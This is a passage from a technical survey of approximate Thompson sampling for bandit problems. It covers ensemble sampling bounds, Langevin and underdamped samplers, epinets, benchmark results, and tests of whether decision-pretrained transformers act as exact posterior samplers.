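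In a real bandit the copies choose the arms, so their noise affects the data. The player also reuses the same $m$ draws instead of taking a new one each round. Suppose one arm has a known mean and another, untried arm has a 5% chance of being better. Thompson sampling tries the untried arm after 20 rounds on average. With 30 copies, there is a 21% chance that no copy ranks the untried arm first, and then the player never tries it.

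Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, prove that with too few copies, regret in a linear bandit can grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Suppose the arms are all vectors of length at most 1 in $d$ dimensions, so the best arm under any copy points along that copy's weights. The starting weights of $m$ copies span at most $m$ dimensions. The player therefore only pulls arms within that span, and the payouts change the copies only within it, so the player learns nothing about any other direction. If $m\le d/2$, there is a problem on which, with probability at least 1/2, regret is at least $T/4$ for every $T$.

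With a short list of arms, the arm that looks best usually has features outside the span of those already pulled, so pulling it adds a new direction. This may be why small ensembles often work. Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, note that ensembles of 30 or fewer models have beaten other leading methods in many practical problems.

### How many copies are enough?

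In *Ensemble Sampling*, Lu and Van Roy (2017) bounded the method's regret by Thompson sampling's regret plus an error in each round, but Janz and colleagues list the proof as incorrect. Qin and colleagues proved that the method's Bayesian regret approaches Thompson sampling's as the ensemble grows. Their guarantee needs about $dT$ copies for $T$ rounds, so the player would never use most of them.

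Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023), in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, reduced the number of copies to order $d\ln T$, but with a larger regret bound. They analysed a version that randomly flips the sign of the chosen copy's noise. The 2026 paper drops the flip and lowers the regret bound to order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, matching Agrawal and Goyal's widened Thompson sampling. It proves that, with high probability, in every round and every direction, at least a tenth of the copies have sufficiently optimistic noise.

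*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) redraws all the noise roughly whenever the precision in some direction has doubled since the last redraw, but keeps all the payout data. The proof then has to control each set of noise only for a short stretch, so fewer copies suffice. The table gives the leading terms for 30 features and 10,000 rounds, without constants.

| Analysis | Copies | With $d=30$, $T=10{,}000$ | Order of regret |
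|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | $dT$ | 300,000 | $\sqrt{dT}$ (Bayesian) |
| *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* | $d\ln T$ | 276 | $d^{5/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Janz and colleagues | $d\ln T$ | 276 | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Hwang and Oh | $d\ln d+d\ln\ln T$ | 169 | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |

The missing constants are large. For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, Janz and colleagues' theorem would require 1.1 million copies here, although their proof needs only about 14,000. The corresponding condition in Hwang and Oh's proof gives about 11,400. All three figures exceed the number of rounds. In their simulation of this size, Hwang and Oh set the constants to 1, which gave 178 copies with redraws and 553 without. Regret was similar, and the version with redraws ran in 0.18 seconds instead of 0.26. The simulation is evidence that small ensembles work on that problem, but neither theorem covers ensembles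 that small.

Redrawing the noise turns every copy into an exact draw from the widened posterior, so the player can do it only in models that allow exact sampling. This limits its usefulness, because ensembles are attractive mainly for models where exact sampling is impossible. Hwang and Oh leave nonlinear payouts to future work.

### Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling needs only the gradient of the log-posterior. If $U(\theta)$ is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, each step is

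$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - h\,\nabla U(\theta) + \sqrt{2h}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. Without the noise, this is gradient descent towards the most probable value. With the noise and a small enough step, the values of $\theta$ eventually follow a distribution close to the posterior.

The step size is the usual point of failure. For a Gaussian posterior with variance $v$, the long-run variance of the samples is

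$$\frac{v}{1-h/(2v)}.$$

When the step size $h$ is a tenth of the posterior variance $v$, the variance of the samples is 5% too large. With $h=v$ it is twice the correct value, and with $h\ge2v$ the samples diverge. Smaller steps reduce this error but leave successive samples closer together. With $h=v/10$, a sample still has, on average, 35% of its original distance from the mean after ten steps. The posterior also narrows as payouts arrive, so a fixed step size eventually becomes too large. If the noise variance is 1, a step size of 0.01 makes the samples diverge after about 200 pulls.

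Mazumdar and colleagues therefore shrink the step size in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ pulls of an arm, and start each round from the last round's sample. That sample is already close to the new posterior, so a fixed number of steps per round is enough however long the task lasts. Each step can also use a small random batch of past payouts. They prove logarithmic regret when the log-likelihood is smooth and strongly concave, which rules out posteriors with several separate peaks.

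Their accuracy requirement is loose. They measure error by Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. They allow an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, the same order as the posterior's width. For a Gaussian posterior, a sampler that always returned the posterior mean would satisfy the bound.

Such a player would still explore, because the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the final sample. The theory requires this noise to be much wider than the posterior. With exact sampling, Mazumdar and colleagues raise the posterior to the power $1/(8d\kappa^3)$, where $\kappa\geq 1$ measures how unevenly curved the log-likelihoods are. With $d=10$ parameters and $\kappa=2$, this multiplies the standard deviation by about 25. The Langevin version adds noise of a similar order, so in the proof most of the exploration comes from the added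 noise rather than from the Langevin steps.

In simulations with Gaussian arms, Thompson sampling with Langevin approximations had regret close to that of exact Thompson sampling. When the prior ranked the arms in exactly the wrong order, the version with random batches did slightly better than exact sampling. Mazumdar and colleagues suggest that its extra randomness may have protected it from the bad prior.

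Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Approximate Thompson Sampling with Underdamped Langevin Monte Carlo*, give each sample a velocity as well as a position. The gradient changes the velocity and friction reduces it, and the sample keeps moving in a consistent direction for longer. Under similar smoothness and concavity conditions, the computation needed for logarithmic regret grows as $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$, up to logarithmic factors.

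### Avoiding a moving target

Each payout changes the posterior, so an ordinary Langevin player is always chasing a new target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, avoid this by using each payout only once. After the $n$th payout $X_n$ from an arm, the player makes one Langevin step from the current estimate and then moves only part of the way:

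$$\omega = \theta_{n-1} + h\,\nabla\log p(X_n\mid\theta_{n-1}) + \sqrt{2h}\,\varepsilon_n, \qquad \theta_n = (1-\gamma_n)\,\theta_{n-1}+\gamma_n\,\omega.$$

The weight $\gamma_n$ shrinks as $1/n$. On average, each step follows the gradient of a fixed function that is maximized at the true parameter. The player chooses an arm by drawing from a normal distribution centered at $\theta_n$ with variance $1/(\tau n)$, where $\tau$ is a constant. The player doesn't need to store past payouts, and regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors.

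The method does not sample from the posterior. For an arm with noise of variance 1 and $\gamma_n = 1/(hn)$, the estimate $\theta_n$ is the average of the payouts, each with its own added noise of variance $2/h$. Each copy in an ensemble has the same kind of estimate. The fresh exploration comes from the normal draw, whose width the player sets directly.

For such an arm, the proof requires $\tau$ to be at most 1/256, which makes the draw at least 16 times as wide as the posterior. The leading term of the regret bound is then about 4,000 times the Lai-Robbins limit. Wang and colleagues used $\tau = 1$ in the experiments that varied other settings, which worked in practice but is far outside the range the theorem covers.

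The main experiments had 10 or 50 Gaussian or mixed-Gaussian arms and lasted 10,000 rounds. With Gaussian arms and a gap of 0.1, the new method had lower final regret than the upper-confidence-bound method, ordinary Thompson sampling and the method of Mazumdar and colleagues. But the version tested averaged gradients over several recent payouts and began by pulling every arm several times. Regret could grow almost linearly if either setting was very small or $\tau$ was too large. Values around 20 worked well for the two settings. With 50 arms, pulling each arm 20 times at the start takes a tenth of the rounds.

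### Uncertainty for neural networks

A neural network has too many weights for exact Bayesian updating, and its posterior is not log-concave, so the Langevin guarantees do not apply. One shortcut is to treat only the last layer as uncertain. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, and predicts the payout as a weighted sum of them. The player trains the whole network as usual, then does exact Bayesian linear regression on $\phi(x)$ and draws the last layer's weights from its Gaussian posterior. With 100 units in the last layer, the regression needs only a 100-by-100 matrix.

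The calculation is exact only if $\phi$ is right. If the network has learned to ignore a feature that has not mattered so far, two inputs that differ only in that feature have the same $\phi$. The posterior then treats a new kind of input as a familiar one, and the player has no reason to explore it.

Variational inference can cover all the weights. It usually gives each weight an independent normal distribution and adjusts the means and variances to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the divergence that Phan and colleagues' second theorem showed to be unsafe on its own. Ignoring correlations can make the approximation too narrow for some choices and too wide for others. Suppose two arms' means each have a posterior standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The best independent fit gives each a standard deviation of 0.44. If a third arm has a known mean 1 above the other two estimates,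 the chance that the first arm's draw beats it falls from 16% under the posterior to 1.1% under the fit. But the difference between the first two arms has a standard deviation of 0.62 under the fit and 0.45 under the posterior, so the player explores too much between them.

An epinet is a small extra network that represents uncertainty without approximating Bayes' rule directly. The prediction for input $x$ is

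$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(\phi(x),z) + \sigma^P(x,z),$$

where $\mu$ is the main network, $z$ is a random vector, $\sigma^L$ is a small trainable network and $\sigma^P$ is a fixed random one. In training, $\sigma^L$ learns to cancel the variation that $\sigma^P$ causes on inputs with data. On unfamiliar inputs the predictions still vary with $z$. To act, the player draws one $z$ and picks the action with the highest prediction, so one trained model can supply as many draws as the player wants.

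*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* compares epinets with ensembles, dropout (randomly switching off units) and other methods on the earlier bandit with 1,000 arms. The epinet had the lowest regret, averaged over 30 runs, and used a small fraction of the computation of a large ensemble. In a set of reinforcement-learning tasks, plain ensembles and dropout behaved much like a single network. Only the epinet and an ensemble with fixed random prior functions consistently solved the large versions of the hardest exploration task.

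The bandit comparison favours methods with prior functions. A random two-layer network generates the payouts, and the epinet's $\sigma^P$ consists of draws from the same kind of network, so the epinet starts with nearly the right prior. The reinforcement-learning tasks are better evidence because the prior functions did not match those problems. The researchers rescaled the prior functions for these tasks using 100 steps of random play, but the epinet was still somewhat sensitive to their scale.

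### Two benchmarks

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek made the first large comparison of these methods in 2018, in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*. Many approximations that worked well in ordinary prediction did surprisingly poorly when they had to guide choices, while the simple last-layer method was among the more reliable ones. One reason, which Anand and Liaw also stress, is that a bandit player has to update the model repeatedly as data arrive, so a method that converges slowly has to stop before its uncertainty estimates are good.

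The 2018 study also introduced the wheel bandit, a test of exploration in which each context is a random point in a disc. One of the five arms, the safe arm, gives a slightly higher reward than the others except in a thin outer ring. There, the best arm is one of the other four, depending on the quadrant, and its reward is far higher. In the version that Anand and Liaw use, the safe arm's reward is 1.2 and the best arm's reward in the ring is 50. If the ring begins at 99% of the radius, only 2% of contexts fall in it, about 100 in 5,000 rounds. A player who settles on the safe arm too early would lose 48.8 in reward on each of them.

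Anand and Liaw tested Feel-Good Thompson sampling, which adds a bonus for optimistic models, on fourteen synthetic and real-world benchmarks. In the simplest benchmark, a linear bandit with 20 weights, five arms and 10,000 rounds, they varied the size of the bonus. The table gives average regret over ten runs for plain Langevin sampling and for a version with a Metropolis correction, an accept-or-reject step that removes the error due to the step size.

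| Size of bonus | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | 62.6 | 62.7 | 50.8 | 235.8 | 612.7 |
| Langevin with correction | 61.3 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 212.8 | 528.3 |

The table only partly supports Anand and Liaw's conclusion that larger bonuses help accurate samplers and hurt noisy ones. A bonus of 0.1 lowered the less accurate sampler's regret by about as much as the typical variation between runs, and did not help the more accurate one. Bonuses of 0.5 and above hurt both, on a problem where sampling is easy. The averages are also noisy, since the plain sampler with a bonus of 0.5 has an average of 213.0 in their other main table instead of 235.8.

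The real-world tasks are classification datasets turned into bandits. The player sees an example, picks a label and earns a reward of 1 if the label is correct. The table gives average regret over five runs, with 15,000 rounds for Covertype and 10,000 for the others. NeuralUCB uses upper confidence bounds on the last layer.

| Dataset | Langevin | Langevin with bonus | $\epsilon$-greedy network | NeuralUCB |
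|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 | 3,505 | 2,658 | 2,444 |
| Covertype | 7,594 | 7,568 | 4,629 | 4,798 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,220 | 2,198 | 2,005 | 2,112 |
| Mushroom | 351 | 435 | 154 | 214 |
| Shuttle | 210 | 214 | 372 | 2,981 |
| MNIST | 1,706 | 2,882 | 1,905 | 1,719 |

The bonus raised average regret on four of the six datasets and barely changed it on the other two. This fits the second half of their conclusion better, since sampling the weights of a whole network is hard. But the players with the bonus used settings that the researchers had chosen for the players without it, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

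The network with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration had the lowest regret on three datasets, although it does not estimate uncertainty. It may have needed little deliberate exploration because the examples are so varied, as in Bastani and colleagues' results on greedy play.

### Did a better approximation lower regret?

The cleanest comparison in the benchmark is between the two versions of Langevin sampling without a bonus, which differ only in the correction. With 40 weights, the correction lowered regret from 129 to 101, well outside the run-to-run noise. With 20 weights, it lowered regret from 94 to 57 at one temperature setting and made no clear difference at the other. The two versions also performed about equally in a logistic bandit, where each payout is a success or a failure.

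A bad enough approximation greatly increased regret. One Langevin variant saves computation by estimating gradients from small batches and correcting them with an older full gradient. Its regret was 73 with 20 weights but 19,237 with 40, against 129 for the ordinary version.

However, both versions of Langevin sampling did much better than exact sampling in the linear bandits, where the posterior has a closed form. Thompson sampling with exact draws had a regret of 115 with 20 weights and 205 with 40. The gap is probably because the methods sampled from distributions of different widths. Exact Thompson sampling multiplies the posterior variance by an adjustable constant, and the Langevin methods have a temperature setting with a similar effect. Plain Langevin sampling had a regret of 63 with one temperature setting and 94 with another. The two settings differed in the starting value and in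 whether the temperature followed a schedule. A low regret in this benchmark may therefore reflect a well-chosen width more than an accurate posterior.

Tuning may also explain why the version with velocity did worse than the ordinary one, despite its better guarantee. Anand and Liaw used a friction of 0.1, and the gap narrowed as friction increased. Zheng and colleagues set friction to 2 in their analysis, on their own scale, so 0.1 may have been too low.

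With neural networks, regret also depends on how well the network predicts. On Covertype, the Langevin player still chose the wrong label in 46% of the last 500 rounds, compared with 22% for the $\epsilon$-greedy player. Exploration should have mattered little by then, so the Langevin network had probably learned a worse model of the labels. Adding noise to all the weights can make predictions worse, and we can't tell this apart from poor exploration by regret alone. On Adult, even the lowest regret is hard to interpret. If the task is the usual one of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, about 24% of people do, and always guessing "no" would give a regret of about 2,400, roughly the same as the best method.

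The benchmark reports regret but not how far each sampler's draws were from the exact posterior. In the linear bandits, researchers could measure that distance, give every sampler the same target width, and vary only the step size or the number of steps. For neural networks, they could freeze the trained layers and compare samplers on the last layer alone, where the exact posterior is also available.

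## Does a network trained on many bandits become a posterior sampler?

Ensembles and Langevin samplers do their computation during the task, but a player can instead do nearly all of it beforehand by training one network on many simulated bandits and then keeping its weights fixed. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed the version that most later work builds on, the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence, in this case a record of pulls and payouts. In theory, a perfectly trained DPT is an exact Thompson sampler. However, *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that trained networks fail tests that an exact sampler would pass, although some of them play almost as well as Thompson sampling.

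### Learning from tasks with known answers

Lee and colleagues' simplest tasks have five arms. Each arm's mean reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the rewards have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

1. Draw a task, which here is a set of five arm means.
2. Record up to 500 pulls in that task, with their payouts. Almost any rule can choose the pulls. Lee and colleagues used random pulls whose frequencies vary a lot from record to record.
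3. Label the record with the task's best arm. The simulator knows the means, so the label costs nothing and is always right.
4. Feed the record to the network and adjust the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln q(a^*\mid D)$, at every point in the record. Here $D$ is the record so far, $a^*$ is the label, and $q(a\mid D)$ is the probability that the network gives to arm $a$.

The loss has no term for reward, regret or exploration. In a new task, the player starts with an empty record, draws an arm from the network's output probabilities, pulls it, adds the reward to the record and repeats. The weights don't change, so all the learning within a task happens through the growing record.

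### Why the ideal network matches probabilities

Many training tasks can produce the same record. Let $p_a$ be the share of those tasks in which arm $a$ is the best. The average loss on that record is then

$$-\sum_a p_a\ln q_a = -\sum_a p_a\ln p_a + \sum_a p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the network, and the KL divergence is zero only when $q=p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs $p_a$ for every arm and every record. This $p_a$ is the posterior probability that arm $a$ is the best, with the training tasks as the prior. Drawing an arm from these probabilities is probability matching, which is Thompson sampling.

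In the first section's example, arm A has six successes in ten pulls and the player has never pulled arm B. If the training tasks have uniformly distributed success rates, B is the better arm in 5/12 of the tasks that produce this record, so the network minimizes its loss by giving B a probability of 0.417. If it gave B only 0.274, the figure from the faulty posterior, its average loss on such records would be 0.047 nats higher.

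A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) samples from the posterior over which arm is best without representing the arms' means. It gives the probability that each arm is the best, but not an interval for an arm's success rate.

The loss penalises $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, so it discourages the network from ruling out an arm that might be the best. But Phan and colleagues' first theorem covers this divergence, so a network whose loss always stays close to the minimum can still have linear regret.

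### What the equivalence assumes

Lee and colleagues prove that DPT and Thompson sampling choose arms with the same probabilities, under two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the network has learned the exact probabilities for every record. The paper supports this with a bound for a finite family of $|F|$ possible networks, one of which is exactly right. After training on $N$ tasks, the average squared total variation distance from the right probabilities is at most about $2\ln|F|/N$. This bound is very loose for real networks. The paper's transformer, with four layers and 32 numbers per position, has roughly 50,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, the bound for 80,000 training tasks is about 28, although a squared distance can't exceed 1. Getting the typical distance down to 0.05 would take about 900 million tasks by this bound. The bound also averages over records like those in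 training, and the records that a network creates through its own choices may look different.

The second assumption, which Lee and colleagues call compliance, is about how the record came about. Each recorded pull may depend on the earlier part of the record but not on the hidden arm means. The probability of a record in a given task is

$$\prod_j \pi(a_j\mid D_{j-1})\;P(r_j\mid a_j,\text{task}),$$

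where $\pi$ is the rule that chose the pulls. If $\pi$ doesn't depend on the task, it cancels in Bayes' rule, and only the payouts count as evidence. The ideal network is then the same whichever compliant rule made the records, as long as the rules can produce the same records.

The condition fails if an expert who knows the answer makes some of the pulls. Suppose each pull goes to the better of two arms with probability 0.6. A record with six pulls of A and four of B then favours A by a factor of $(0.6/0.4)^2 = 2.25$ from the pull counts alone. A network trained on such records learns to treat pull counts as evidence, so when it chooses its own pulls, it would treat its early choices as if an expert had made them. Lee and colleagues trained a network on expert-biased records and tested it on choosing an arm from a fixed record. They found that it behaved like a method that picks the arm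 with the highest lower confidence bound, which avoids arms with few pulls.

Under these two assumptions, the equivalence holds in any new task, but the network matches a Thompson sampler whose prior is the distribution of training tasks. Low regret is therefore guaranteed only if new tasks also resemble the training tasks. Suppose no task is more than $C$ times as common in use as it was in training. Regret is never negative, so the average regret in use is at most $C$ times the average regret on training tasks. For five arms and 500 rounds, Russo and Van Roy's bound is 45, so with $C=10$ the guarantee is a regret of at most 450, when the maximum possible is 500. If some new task never occurs in training, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

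### Can a transformer approximate Thompson sampling, and how much training does it need?

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replace the assumption of exact learning with a bound on the error. For records of length $T$ and $n$ training tasks, the expected total reward of the trained network differs from that of Thompson sampling by at most order

$$T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

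The number $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the family of networks, $\varepsilon$ measures how closely the best network in the family can imitate Thompson sampling, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor $T^2$ arises, as in the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, because a small error in any round can change every later round.

The distribution ratio $\mathcal R$ measures how much the recorded play differs from Thompson sampling's play. It is 1 if Thompson sampling produced the records. If the recorder instead picks among five arms at random, it has probability $5^{-100}$ of pulling one particular arm for 100 rounds, so for a player who would do that, the ratio is about $10^{70}$. Varied records make the ratio much smaller. In the recipe of Lee and colleagues, about 2% of records consist entirely of pulls of any given arm, so the ratio for the same player is at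 most 50.

To bound $\varepsilon$, Lin and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate Thompson sampling in a linear bandit with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. In their construction, some layers estimate the bandit's weights by accelerated gradient descent, and others compute the matrix square root that gives the posterior its spread. For $T$ rounds, the construction needs on the order of $\sqrt T$ layers, up to logarithmic factors, and its log choice probabilities can match those of Thompson sampling to any desired accuracy. The proof shows that suitable transformer weights exist, but not that training finds them.

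Combining the two results bounds the regret by a term of order $d\sqrt T$, as for Thompson sampling itself, plus a term for the error from limited training. For a realistic problem with ten arms, two features and 200 rounds, making the second term as small as the first would take about $10^{14}$ training tasks, even with $\mathcal R=1$ and ignoring constants and logarithms. Lee and colleagues generated only a million tasks for a problem of that size, and their network still did well.

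Lin and colleagues also cover cases where nobody knows the best arm and researchers estimate the label from the record. They require the label to be close to a random draw from the posterior given the whole record. The arm that looks best at the end would be the wrong label. In the example with arms A and B, that label would always be A, so the network would learn to give B zero probability.

### Experiments in 2023 and 2024

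In the five-armed Gaussian bandit, Lee and colleagues' DPT matched Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound method over 500 rounds, averaged across 200 new tasks. The Thompson sampler wasn't exact either, because its prior was Gaussian, with the right mean and variance, while the true arm means were drawn from a uniform distribution.

In linear bandits, the network outperformed the Thompson sampler that generated its training data. That sampler ignored the arms' features and the network never received them, yet the network came close to LinUCB, which uses them. It could outperform the sampler because its training labels were the true best arms. Under a prior over linear tasks, the posterior uses the fact that each arm's payouts give information about the others. Algorithm distillation, an earlier method, trains a network to predict the next action of the algorithm that generated its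 data, so it can only be expected to copy that algorithm.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, addressed the mismatch between recorded play and the network's own play. After 50 rounds of ordinary training, the network generated two-thirds of the training records, which the researchers still labelled with the true best actions. This lowered regret on new tasks, including for a DPT on tasks with 20 arms. The results were worse when only a tenth of the records came from the network.

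They also prove that the choice of loss matters when actions are numbers, such as prices. Minimising squared error teaches the network to output the average of the possible best actions, without any randomness, which can lead to linear regret. For example, suppose the payout is $wa$ plus noise, where the player chooses $a$ between −1 and 1, and $w$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The best action is either 1 or −1, so the network chooses their average, 0. Choosing 0 reveals nothing about $w$, so the network chooses 0 forever and earns on average 1 less per round than the best action would.

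One of their results fits the theory poorly. In a bandit with 20 arms, only four possible tasks and 100 rounds, their trained network had lower regret than posterior sampling with the correct prior over the four tasks. Posterior sampling made worse choices in the early rounds, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the network was greedier. Greedy play loses little in this problem because, with only four tasks, nearly every arm's payouts help to tell them apart. If the posterior gives the four tasks probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, posterior sampling acts on an unlikely task in 30% of rounds and probably learns little more from those pulls than from pulling the best arm for the most likely task. But the network was trained to match posterior sampling, so it missed its target even though its regret was lower.

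### Networks trained for reward

Researchers can also train a network directly on the total reward it earns over a task, averaged over many tasks. The best possible network for this objective is the Bayes-optimal player, not the Thompson sampler. In 2020, Mikulik and co-authors compared networks trained this way with Bayes-optimal players on prediction and bandit tasks and found that they behaved very similarly.

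The two targets can be far apart. With one round left in the example with A and B, the total variation distance between the action distributions of the two ideal networks is 0.417. A network trained for reward could therefore fail a test for Thompson sampling even if it had learned its own target perfectly.

### Two properties of every posterior sampler

Chen and colleagues use a broader definition of a posterior sampler than Thompson sampling. A network qualifies if its probabilities can be written as

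$$q(a\mid D)=\int K(a\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

for some prior and some fixed rule $K$ for choosing an arm when the means are $\theta$. Thompson sampling is the case in which $K$ always picks the best arm. A network with an odd prior can still pass, so a failure can't be blamed on the prior. Two properties follow from the definition.

The first is sufficient-statistic invariance. For an arm with Gaussian payouts, known noise variance $\sigma^2$, $N$ pulls and a total payout of $S$, the likelihood depends on the mean $\mu$ only through

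$$\exp\left(\frac{\mu S}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\mu^2N}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Two records with the same $N$ and $S$ for every arm therefore give the same posterior, and the network should output the same probabilities for both. This also holds for success-or-failure payouts. It would not hold for a Bayesian player who was unsure of the noise level, because the spread of the payouts would then carry information about the noise.

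The second is the martingale property. If a player uses their own forecasts to imagine the rest of the record, their future probabilities must average to their current one, so they can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. In the example, B has a 0.417 chance of being the better arm. If the player pulls B next, a success raises this to 0.641 and a failure lowers it to 0.192. The player considers both results equally likely, so the average is still 0.417.

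### What Chen and colleagues tested

Chen and colleagues used the same five-armed Gaussian bandit, a five-armed bandit with success-or-failure payouts, and a linear bandit with ten arms and two features. They trained on 80,000 tasks with up to 500 pulls for the first two, and on 800,000 tasks with up to 200 pulls for the linear bandit. Their networks were as small as those of Lee and colleagues but also received each pull's position in the record.

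The invariance tests compared the network's probabilities before and after a change to the record that kept each arm's number of pulls and total payout the same. One change sorted the pulls from lowest to highest payout. The other replaced each payout with the arm's average plus random noise, centred so that the total stayed the same. Each test used 5,000 new tasks. Some records came from a fixed rule (offline) and others from the network's own play (online). A Hotelling test, a version of the $t$-test for several averages at once, then checked whether the average change in the arms' probabilities was zero.

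Testing the martingale property requires a network that can also predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants with an extra output for the reward. DPT' learns to predict the best arm and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next pull and reward in records made by Thompson sampling. For each test, they had the network continue one starting record 5,000 times and compared the average of its later probabilities with the starting ones.

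The table shows how many tests rejected the property at the 5% level.

| Network | Invariance | Martingale property |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | not testable |
| DPT' | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Both exceptions, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, are among the 15 tests of GDPT on success-or-failure bandits with online starting records. Most of the other p-values in the study are far below $10^{-10}$.

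Chen and colleagues also built versions of DPT and DPT' whose outputs can't depend on the order of the record, so sorting it changed nothing. Every replacement test in the Gaussian bandit still rejected, as did every martingale test of DPT'. Sensitivity to order is therefore not the main cause of the rejections.

### How large are the violations?

A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a violation, not the violation's size. With five arms and 5,000 samples, the Hotelling test rejects when the average change is about 0.044 standard deviations of the individual changes. If sorting shifts the network's probabilities by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05, an average shift of 0.002 is enough. The published p-values imply that sorting a 50-pull offline Gaussian record changes DPT's probabilities by about 0.32 standard deviations on average. A p-value below $10^{-300}$ implies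 an average change of more than 0.53 standard deviations. These changes are substantial relative to the spread of the individual changes, but the p-values don't reveal that spread, so the absolute size of the changes can't be recovered from them.

The averages could also hide large changes. The five arms are interchangeable in the Gaussian and success-or-failure bandits, so a network that treated them all alike would give each arm an average probability of 1/5 both before and after sorting. The average change would then be zero even if sorting greatly changed the probabilities for every record. The rejections in these bandits must therefore come from networks that treat some arms differently from others when a record looks unusual. The rejections still prove a violation, since an exact sampler's probabilities wouldn't change at all.

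The altered records are also very different from the training records. A record of 500 pulls in order of payout would almost never occur by chance. The replacement noise in the Gaussian bandit has a standard deviation of 0.58 before centring, nearly twice the true noise of 0.3. An exact posterior sampler would ignore both differences, but training doesn't reward the network for doing so. The tests show that the networks don't calculate the posterior for every possible record, but provide weaker evidence about how the networks handle the records that come up in ordinary play.

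DPT' has a problem that no amount of training would fix. As Chen and colleagues describe it, DPT' forecasts the reward of the best arm, which is higher on average than the reward of an arm that may not be the best. In the example, B's next pull succeeds with probability 0.5, but with probability 0.77 if B is the better arm. A perfectly trained DPT' would continue the record with these inflated rewards, so its average probability for B after one more pull would be 0.466 instead of 0.417. It would therefore fail the martingale test even though its choice probabilities were exactly right.

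GDPT's forecasts don't have this bias, so its results are more informative, and they are milder. In the success-or-failure bandit with an online starting record of 50 pulls, its five p-values are between 0.013 and 0.099. A probability has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average drift for any arm is at most about 0.025. With a starting record of 200 pulls or more, all p-values for this bandit are below $10^{-23}$. But by then a good player is usually nearly certain and the probabilities hardly vary between continuations, so a tiny drift is enough to reject.

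The comparison with Thompson sampling is closer to what a player cares about. In the Gaussian bandit, Chen and colleagues report a gap between plain DPT and Thompson sampling, while GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's. On offline records, DPT and GDPT chose about equally good arms, but their choice probabilities still differed, with a total variation distance above zero.

Even a perfect DPT would differ from their Thompson sampler if that sampler had a Gaussian prior, as Lee and colleagues' did, so a distance above zero is not necessarily a problem. Suppose one arm has a known mean of 0.99 and another is untried. The untried arm is better with probability 1% under the true uniform prior and 4.5% under the Gaussian prior.

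Similar regret limits how bad the errors can be. Suppose the five arms have means of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 5/6. By the Lai-Robbins formula, a good player's regret is about 14 over 500 rounds. A network that also gave 5% of its pulls to the four worse arms at random would have about 10 more, which would be easy to see when comparing regret. An error that only moves pulls between two nearly equal arms would not show up. Slightly too little exploration might not show up either, since it can lower regret in a short task and raise it in a long one.

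### Tasks unlike the training tasks

Most tests on unfamiliar bandits have changed only the payout noise. Lee and colleagues' DPT did well at noise levels it hadn't trained on, and also when payouts were successes and failures instead of Gaussian. The second result may not last over longer periods, because the network trained with a noise variance of 0.09, while an arm with a success rate of 1/2 has a variance of 0.25. A sampler that had learned the Gaussian posterior exactly would use only 36% of the true variance. By Fan and Glynn's result for Gaussian arms, its regret would grow at least about as fast as $T^{0.64}$, which would be hard to see in 500 rounds.

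Wang and colleagues tried a similar change in a pricing problem, training with a noise variance of 0.2 and testing with 0.1 and 0.3. Their network had lower regret than the standard methods in both tests. It also kept its advantage in an inventory problem when they doubled the length of the task to 200 rounds.

Changing the arms' means would be a harder test, because the exact posterior can fail it too. An ideal DPT trained on means between 0 and 1 assigns no probability to means above 1. If two arms in a new task have means of 1.2 and 1.5, their posteriors under the training prior both concentrate just below 1. When both arms have been pulled equally often, the ideal network would give the worse arm a probability of about 29%, however many pulls there were. A trained network might do better or worse, since training doesn't constrain its output for such records.

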